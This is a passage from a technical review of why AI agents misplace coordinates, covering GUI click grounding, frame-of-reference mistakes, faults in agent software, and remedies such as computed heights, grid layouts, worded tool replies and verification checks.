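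*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared how many tasks models completed with and without having to find positions on the screen themselves. Android apps supply a list of the elements on the screen with their coordinates. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 80% of tasks when it chose the action and the software took the coordinates from this list, but only 45% when it had to supply the coordinates from the screenshot. AgentCPM-GUI, a smaller model trained to operate phones, fell only from 60% to 57%. Some of Gemini's drop could come from conversion errors, but if the software had misread every position, Gemini would have completed far fewer than 45% of tasks.

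#### Drawing tasks that need an exact point

Most buttons are large enough to forgive a small error. If R is the area of the button and p is the position of the click, the click works whenever p is inside R. Wei, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PAGER*, tested models on drawings in the geometry program GeoGebra, where the click has to land within a small distance ε of an exact point p\*:

‖p − p\*‖ ≤ ε.

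A misplaced point also spoils every line and circle that depends on it.

The model has to convert the coordinates of the geometry problem into pixels on the drawing area. If the area is W pixels wide and H high, the conversion is

p = (W(x − x<sub>min</sub>) / (x<sub>max</sub> − x<sub>min</sub>), H(y<sub>max</sub> − y) / (y<sub>max</sub> − y<sub>min</sub>)),

where the minimum and maximum values are the edges of the visible part of the graph. The second part uses y<sub>max</sub> − y because y increases upward on the graph but downward on the screen. Take the chair from the earlier example, at (6, 10), on a drawing area of 1000 by 600 pixels that shows x from 0 to 20 and y from 0 to 12. It belongs at pixel (300, 100). A model that forgets to reverse y puts it at (300, 500), near the bottom.

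The table gives the results as percentages. The parameters of an action are mostly positions, though they also include typed text.

| Model | Right type of action | Right parameters | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.9 | 36.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 31.7 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.2 | 66.7 | 5.8 |

The models nearly always knew whether to click, draw or type, but often got the details wrong. A "task" here is probably one part of a drawing, such as a single circle, because there were only 463 test problems and some published success rates are lower than one in 463. Each task takes 4.2 actions on average. If Claude got each action right 36.4% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete about 1.4% of tasks, which is close to the actual result.

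The scores don't show how many errors came from the coordinate convention. A model trained on a scale from 0 to 1000 that has to answer in pixels would also choose the right action but give the wrong location. All three models now have successors, which may do better.

### Left in the image and smaller x

On a screen, something further left always has a smaller x. *SPACENUM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models also apply this rule when the task defines the axes differently. In its layout tests, one object marks the origin and a second sets the direction of the axes. The model either sees an image of the scene and has to choose the right coordinates for a third object, or gets coordinates and has to choose the matching image.

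Suppose a task places the origin at a lamp and defines positive x as the direction from the lamp to a chair, which appears to the left of the lamp in the image. A piano even further left then has a larger x than the chair. A model that equates left with smaller x gives the piano a negative coordinate. The sign is wrong because the model used the image's frame of reference instead of the task's.

Zhang and colleagues found this mistake in the models' written reasoning. One model wrote that a piano "should have a smaller x-coordinate" because it was on the left side of the image. Others correctly described an object as behind another but gave it the wrong depth coordinate. The researchers don't count how often this happens, so these cases could be a small part of the errors.

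Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best of the 18 models, averaged 39.8% across all the tests, including those on camera movements, compared with 30% for guessing. Extended reasoning usually changed scores by less than 1 point in the six models tried with it. But replacing the images with simple points or boxes substantially improved the models' answers when they had to give coordinates. Much of the trouble therefore seems to come from working out the layout of a realistic image, before the model relates that layout to the coordinate axes.

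### Faults in the surrounding software

*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) collects 335 confirmed failures in 40 open-source programs that let models operate a screen. The researchers first confirmed 99 faults from users' reports, then searched the other programs for the same mistakes. The collection therefore shows how widespread each fault is among programs but not how often a click goes wrong. Of the 335 failures, 119 produced the wrong behaviour without stopping the program.

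The program Clevrr-Computer has a tool that always reports a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. On the 2560 by 1440 screen, a model that used this size would put the example button at (1440, 270) instead of (1920, 360). The click would miss by about 488 pixels even if the model calculated correctly, because the screen size it received was wrong.

Another program, UI-TARS-desktop, has two parts that round numbers differently. JavaScript's usual rounding turns 360.5 into 361, while Python's turns it into 360. A one-pixel difference rarely matters when clicking a button but could matter when drawing. The program can also fail when the coordinates are correct. It leaves a small transparent status window on the screen, which in one case covered the "send" button of a messaging app. The model clicked in the right place, but the status window received the click and the message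 was never sent.

LaVague, which operates websites, did not click an element because something covered the element's centre, although other parts were exposed. Pywinassistant crashed when a model wrote "x=331 y=79" without a comma between the coordinates.

Shao and colleagues put faults in locating a target, including wrong coordinates and problems like LaVague's, into one category. These faults affected 15 of the 40 programs and made up about 12% of the failures. They put the screen-size and status-window faults in a separate category, for tools that give the model an incomplete or outdated picture of the screen.

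### Finding the step that failed

The position of a missed click often indicates its cause. In the example, the button is at (1920, 360), and the table shows where the click would land for each of several mistakes.

| Mistake | Position of the click | Distance from the button |
|---|---|---|
| Reading normalised coordinates as pixels | (750, 250) | 1,175 pixels |
| Not scaling up from the shrunken screenshot | (1600, 300) | 326 pixels |
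| Assuming a 1920 by 1080 screen | (1440, 270) | 488 pixels |
| Using a position in the crop as a position on the screen | (1280, 720) | 734 pixels |
| Swapping the normalised coordinates | (640, 1080) | 1,469 pixels |
| Measuring y from the bottom | (1920, 1080) | 720 pixels |

A single click can be misleading, so it helps to test several targets. If the scale is wrong, the miss grows with distance from the top left corner, and a click near that corner may still hit its target. If the scale is right but the software doesn't add the position of a crop's corner, every click from that crop misses by the same amount in the same direction. Misses that fit neither pattern are more likely to come from errors in the model's estimates of where things are.

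Either the model or the software could swap two coordinates, so the position alone doesn't show which one made the mistake. To find out, a developer needs a record of the image the model received, the exact text it wrote, the converted position and the window that received the click. The model in the next table gives coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000.

| Position in the working | Position in the model's action | Actual click | Diagnosis |
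|---|---|---|---|
| (750, 250) | (750, 250) | (750, 250) | The software didn't convert the position |
| None, but names the right button | (630, 280) | (1613, 403) | The model misplaced the button |
| (750, 250) | (250, 750) | (640, 1080) | Answer contradiction |
| Pixel (1920, 360) | (750, 250) | (1920, 360) | No error |
| (750, 250) | (750, 250) | (1920, 360), with no effect | Another window may have received the click |

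The second case, in which the model names the right button but clicks somewhere else, isn't an answer contradiction, though it can look like one, because the working never gave a position for the click's coordinates to contradict. Choi and colleagues' grounding errors therefore shouldn't all count as answer contradictions. To find a contradiction, a developer has to compare two positions the model wrote, after converting both to the same convention, as in the fourth case. Once a developer has confirmed a contradiction, the tests described earlier can help find its cause.

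Reading the raw text is also the best protection against scoring mistakes. Frontera Del Valle found five cases in which capable models scored at or near chance because of bugs in the study's own software. In one, the program that read the answers numbered the options in their shuffled order, while the answer key used the original order, so four models appeared to be guessing even though their replies were correct. The scores alone did not reveal the problem.

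Repeating a click can reveal some errors too. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), a companion to the small-object study, treats disagreement between two clicks, by the same model or by two different models, as a warning that one may be wrong. This works best for errors that vary between attempts. If the software reads normalised coordinates as pixels, a model can give (750, 250) every time and always miss by the same 1,175 pixels.

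## Trials of remedies

Trying a remedy can also help show what causes an error. If software takes over one step of the conversion and the errors disappear, the model was probably getting that step wrong. But most remedies change several things at once, so an improvement doesn't always show which change mattered.

Developers can try to remove the errors through training, using methods such as the extra grid training and the rewards for agreement described earlier. *R2IF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, rewarded small models for reasoning that supports the values they pass to a tool. The other remedies change the model's task without retraining it.

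### Letting code work out the height

In a building task with gravity, every block rests on the ground or on another block. Its height follows from its horizontal position and the blocks already there, so the model doesn't need to supply it. Whitten, Chen and Baddam (2026), in *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction*, tried this on a benchmark called Build What I Mean, in which a model adds blocks to a structure on a grid 9 blocks wide, 9 deep and 5 high. The model chooses the colour and the horizontal position (x, z), and ordinary code sets the height:

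y = the smallest value from 0 to 4 for which (x, y, z) is empty.

Suppose the model plans to stack three red blocks at (5, 6) and place one more at (6, 6). If the ground is empty, the code puts the stacked blocks at heights 0, 1 and 2 and the single block at height 0. When Whitten and colleagues had the model write all three coordinates itself, it often miscounted stacks, put blocks one level too high or low, or used the same position twice.

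The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini built the right structure with the full system and with one part removed.

| Version of the system | Correct rounds |
|---|---|
| Full system | 94.6% |
| No program to correct faulty plans | 94.0% |
| No rule for moving along when a position is already occupied | 90.7% |
| No extra hints for troublesome phrases | 83.3% |
| No questions about missing colours or numbers | 76.7% |
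| Model writes all three coordinates | 65.9% |

The 28.7-point drop in the last row probably overstates how much height matters. The code that computes heights also works out references to earlier blocks and keeps track of the current position. Without it, the model had to do those jobs too.

A second experiment isolates the effect better because it used none of the system's other aids. Whitten and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 500 tasks from IGLU, another building dataset. They scored the results by block-level F1, which is twice the number of correct blocks divided by the number of blocks placed plus the number required. A model that places four blocks and gets three of the required four right scores 0.75. Letting code set the height raised the average from 0.723 to 0.798. That removed about 27% of the shortfall from a perfect score, so most of the shortfall had another cause.

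#### "In front of" becomes "on top of"

Whitten and colleagues also wrote 15 hints for phrases that GPT-4o-mini tended to get wrong, and they list five of the errors:

- For "in front of", the model stacked the new block on top of the reference block.
- For "each end" of a row it had just extended, it used the ends of the original row.
- For "the red one", it used an earlier red block instead of the one it had just placed.
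- When it had to extend an L shape, it built through the corner and spoiled the L.
- When it had to lengthen the stem of a T, it built upwards.

These errors come from choosing the wrong reference point or axis, not from arithmetic, so code that computes heights can't correct them. Suppose a red block is at (4, 0, 4) and the block in front of it belongs at (4, 0, 5). If the model gives the horizontal position as (4, 4), the code finds that height 0 is occupied and puts the new block on top of the red one, at (4, 1, 4). The code works as intended, and the new block is stable but in the wrong place. Whenever an instruction contains "in front of", the system avoids this by adding a hint to increase z by 1 and start again from the ground.

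In 12 runs of 160 rounds, the full system failed 104 times. In 57 of these failures, a second language model had given wrong information when the builder asked a question. In another 22, colours were in the wrong positions. The remaining 25 were spatial mistakes, about two per run.

Whitten and colleagues developed the hints from errors that GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, made on this same benchmark. That may be why the larger GPT-4o, also from 2024, scored only 90.3% with the same prompts. But Nemotron-3 Super, a newer open-weight model, reached 96.0% without any tuning of its own, so the system isn't useful only to GPT-4o-mini.

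The rule also works only where gravity applies. It would place the roof of an empty room on the floor, because the lowest empty position in each column is at ground level.

### Tools that answer in words

A tool that measures a scene can return −1.03, which means "left" only to a reader who knows that positive numbers mean "right". The tools in *S-Agent 2.0* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) also state in words what the numbers mean. The system answers questions about photographs and videos. Software reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, and the model queries it for measurements. In one case, the model requested a desk's position from a seated person's viewpoint. The reply gave 1.04 m forward, −1.03 m to the right and 0.21 m up, followed by a sentence placing the desk in front of the person, to the left and above.

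Gong and colleagues added the sentences after studying an earlier system, SpatialClaw, whose tools return bare numbers. Its model sometimes reversed the sign of a rotation it had measured correctly, or read a correct number in the wrong frame of reference. It also overrode good measurements: in one example, the tools showed that a camera had moved 11.6 m backward, but the model looked at the pictures again and answered "forward".

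They then removed parts of their system, using Qwen3.8-27B as the model. MMSI-Bench asks about several photographs of a scene, and ReVSI asks about videos.

| Version | MMSI-Bench | ReVSI |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 66.5 | 82.3 |
| Tools return bare values | 65.2 | 81.1 |
| No stored record of the scene | 63.0 | 79.8 |
| Model can't add or remove objects | 57.7 | 76.4 |

The plain-language sentences made the least difference. The 1.3-point difference on MMSI-Bench is 13 questions out of 1,000, which could be chance. Adding the same kind of reply to SpatialClaw raised its scores by only 0.3 and 1.0 points. Misread signs and frames occur in the transcripts but don't seem to account for many of the wrong answers.

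The most useful feature lets the model add objects to the scene, including an imagined observer with a position and a heading, so that the software can calculate every direction from that observer's viewpoint. The same feature lets the model delete objects that the software detected wrongly, so the drop of 8.8 points without it doesn't measure the effect of viewpoint alone. Still, the scores by type of question suggest that viewpoint mattered. With the same model, S-Agent 2.0 answered 95.2% of ReVSI's questions about relative direction correctly, compared with 77.8% for SpatialClaw, but scored 2.8 points lower than SpatialClaw on distances in metres.

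The model still has to set the observer's heading. Gong and colleagues found that some of the remaining errors came from observers facing the wrong way, in which case the tools return a clear sentence that gives the wrong direction.

Direction words can also hide how close a measurement is to the boundary between two directions. In another example, a camera moved 0.74 m forward and 0.32 m to the left, about 23.4° from straight ahead, and the tool described this as "front-left". If the tool divides the circle into eight equal directions, "front" ends at 22.5°, so a measurement error of one degree could have changed the word. This is a reason to keep the numbers.

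The newest models may not need this help with directions. GPT-6 got 95.7% of the relative-direction questions right without any tools.

### Drawing the layout on a grid

In *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026) gave models a grid to work from in StepGame, the test that asks how two items are related through a chain of statements. The grid is similar to the sketch people often make when following a long description of a layout. The model first turns each sentence into a relation, such as "X is left of W". A program then places the items in the grid's rows and columns, and the model answers from the grid instead of the text.

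The table gives the percentage of correct answers for chains of different lengths. The grids show only the items that the model classified as relevant to the question.

| Model | Working from | 1 relation | 5 relations | 10 relations | Average, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Text | 99 | 79 | 58 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | Grid | 92 | 86 | 84 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Text | 94.2 | 65.4 | 49.8 | 67.0 |
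| Qwen3-32B | Grid | 91.8 | 85.6 | 78.4 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Text | 93 | 36 | 27 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Grid | 92 | 87 | 82 | 86.7 |

All three models did slightly worse with the grid when there was only one relation, since there is nothing to combine and the grid can only add mistakes. With ten relations, the grid helped all three a great deal.

Rajpal and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B the correct relations, so it couldn't misread the sentences. It answered 72% of questions correctly when the relations were in a list and 100% when code had arranged them on a grid. Since the model could read the finished grid without error, its mistakes with the list came from combining the relations. Li reached the same conclusion about StepGame in a thesis, using a different method.

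When the model has to extract the relations itself, some of the errors return. Expressions such as "at the 7 o'clock position" and diagonal relations caused many of them, and a wrong relation puts an item in the wrong cell. The model can also misread a correct grid. In one example, L was in the row above T and one column to its left, but Qwen3-8B answered that L was to the lower left. Row numbers on these grids increase downward, so the model seems to have made the common mistake of reading them as if they increased upward, as on an ordinary plot.

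In a sample of 250 questions, GPT-5.1 answered 51 correctly only when it used the grid and 20 correctly only when it used the text. Choosing the better method for each question could therefore beat using the same one for all of them. Rajpal and colleagues wrote a rule that switches to the grid when a question looks complicated or the model's text answer seems unreliable. On StepGame, this rule was 0.4 to 1.6 points more accurate than always using the grid.

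GPT-5.1 used an average of 249 tokens per question with text, 15,727 with the grid and 17,399 with switching. Its extended reasoning was turned off, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could have done as well by reasoning at length in words. Qwen3-32B had reasoning turned on, and the grid still raised its average by 17 points.

### Running code

A model that writes and runs a program no longer has to do the arithmetic itself. Rodionov and colleagues found that this helped GPT-4.1 with distances between irregular pieces of furniture. But the model still writes the formula, so the program repeats any mistake the model makes in the sign or frame of reference. If the model wrongly writes 7 − 3 for a chair that is 3 m to the left of someone facing east, the program returns (6, 4) every time.

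Gong and colleagues give an example from SpatialClaw in which the model stated a right-hand rule correctly, then wrote code that applied it in reverse. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) studied a model that plays puzzle games partly by writing programs. In 13 of 40 stretches of play, all on levels that another attempt had completed, the model's code contained an incorrect measurement, search or simulation. Not all of these were spatial errors. When a mistake is in code, someone can at least read and test the line that contains it.

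#### Correct results that models reject

Even when the code is right, the model may not use its result. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, used a language model to examine more than 32,000 answers that models trained to run Python gave to mathematics problems. One problem asks for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The model answering it got 18 from its own reasoning and the correct answer, 17, from its code, but gave 18 as its final answer.

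In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning conflicted with its code. In more than half of these conflicts, the answer followed the reasoning. Xu and colleagues also found that the code had returned the correct result in at least 15% of the wrong answers for every model on every test.

The label "Tool Ignored" may be too broad for these cases. They were identified by asking a language model only whether the code's result was correct, so the label would also cover a tested model that accepted the result and then copied it wrongly. Two of the tested models were also told in their prompt that they could choose whether to believe the code's result. A stricter prompt might have reduced the problem.

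Their remedy uses the model's confidence in its own code,

C = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup>,

where n is the number of tokens in the code and each p is the probability of the most likely token at that point. If C is at least 0.96, the software inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise, it inserts one telling the model to reconsider. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points. It might do less for coordinates, because a model that has firmly learned the wrong convention could write the wrong sign with high confidence, and the software would then tell it to trust the result.

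All the models were open-weight, with at most 32 billion parameters, and all the problems were mathematical. The newest models may reject correct results less often.

### Judging values that had to be worked out

Developers sometimes have a second model, called a judge, approve the values that the first model sends to a tool. A judge can easily check a value that appears in the user's request. But in the chair problem, the request contains 4, 7, 2 and 3, and the correct answer is (6, 10), so the judge has to calculate the answer itself.

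In *Judges Follow the Reference* (October 2026), Ma, Wang and colleagues tested seven judges on tool calls for tasks such as booking travel and looking up financial data. They set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct values overall. On the financial tasks, the judges accepted correct values that didn't appear in the text 23 to 32 percentage points less often than correct values that did.

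Some of this caution was reasonable, because only 45% of the values without matching text were correct, compared with 97.5% of the visible ones. But accuracy can't explain why the judges accepted correct defaults from the tool's description 14 to 51 points less often than visible values, since defaults were just as likely to be correct.

Ma and colleagues then hid the source of the correct value and left a wrong value visible. A judge that merely lacked information would rank the correct value higher about half the time. The four judges in this test did so only 27% to 40% of the time, so they tended to rank the visible value higher.

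The judge did better when given an answer worked out by a separate model, which read the full record and wrote down the value it expected without seeing the proposed value. With this answer, the chance that Qwen3.8-27B would score a correct value above a wrong one on multi-step booking tasks rose from 79% to 95%. When the separate model could see the proposed value, it named a wrong value as the expected one up to six times as often.

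The judges also relied on wrong references. When Ma and colleagues replaced the correct reference value with a wrong one, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points on two of the three datasets, and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58 points. A second model that also reverses "left" would therefore lead the judge to approve (6, 4). The study didn't test coordinates or use the most capable general models as judges, so the size of the effect may differ for spatial tasks.

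### Practical checks

#### State the convention and show an example

A prompt should state the coordinate convention and which way the viewer faces. For screen coordinates, it helps to use the scale the model was trained on. A worked example can help when a statement isn't enough, as with Madge and Poesio's model, which reversed north and south.

The example should have a viewer who isn't facing up the grid, as should a good test question. Sidhu and Hockenmaier found that when models got a direction wrong for a viewer facing another way, their answer would generally have been right for one facing up the grid.

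#### Convert the coordinate back into words

Software can reverse the formula from the chair example. If the reference point is r and the answer is p, then

forward = (p − r) · (cos θ, sin θ) and left = (p − r) · (−sin θ, cos θ),

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For (6, 10) and a person at (4, 7) facing east, this gives 2 m forward and 3 m left, as in the original description. The third column of the table shows what happens if the check itself wrongly assumes that the person faces north.

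| Answer | Converted back, facing east | Converted back, wrongly assuming north |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 10), correct | 2 m in front, 3 m left | 3 m in front, 2 m right |
| (6, 4), sign error | 2 m in front, 3 m right | 3 m behind, 2 m right |
| (1, 9), frame error | 3 m behind, 2 m left | 2 m in front, 3 m left |
| (7, 9), axis swap | 3 m in front, 2 m left | 2 m in front, 3 m right |

The check exposes all three errors if it uses the right heading. It must include distances as well as directions, because "in front and to the left" also describes (7, 9). If the heading is wrong, the correct answer fails the check and (1, 9), the answer of a model that made the same mistake, passes. The heading should therefore come from the task's data, not from the model's working.

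A collision check would miss errors such as a lamp on the wrong side of the bed, but it can help a model repair the overlaps it does find. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) describes a checker for machine-tool instructions that sends the model the smallest box enclosing the overlap.

If no formula is available, a developer can ask the model the reverse question, such as where the person is relative to the chair. Cui and colleagues found that image models often gave the same wrong answer after the two objects swapped roles, and reverse questions should catch many errors like this. Rajpal and colleagues measured the correlation between consistency on reversed questions and correct answers. On StepGame, it was about 0.4 for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B but only 0.12 for Llama-3.1-70B. On SpaRTUN, a test with more varied relations, it was between 0.01 and 0.14, so agreement there was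 almost no evidence that an answer was right.

#### Compare the submitted value with the computed one

Developers can look for answer contradictions after a failure, and software can check for them before each action by comparing the last position the model or its code calculated with the one in the tool call. If the code returned (6, 10) and the call contains (6, 4), the software can stop before anything moves. It shouldn't automatically substitute the code's result, because the model may have noticed a mistake in the code. Converting both positions back into words will usually show which one fits the instruction.

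When the code has passed its checks, the software can send the code's result straight to the tool. Because the model doesn't have to write the coordinate again, it can't miscopy the number or replace it with one of its own.
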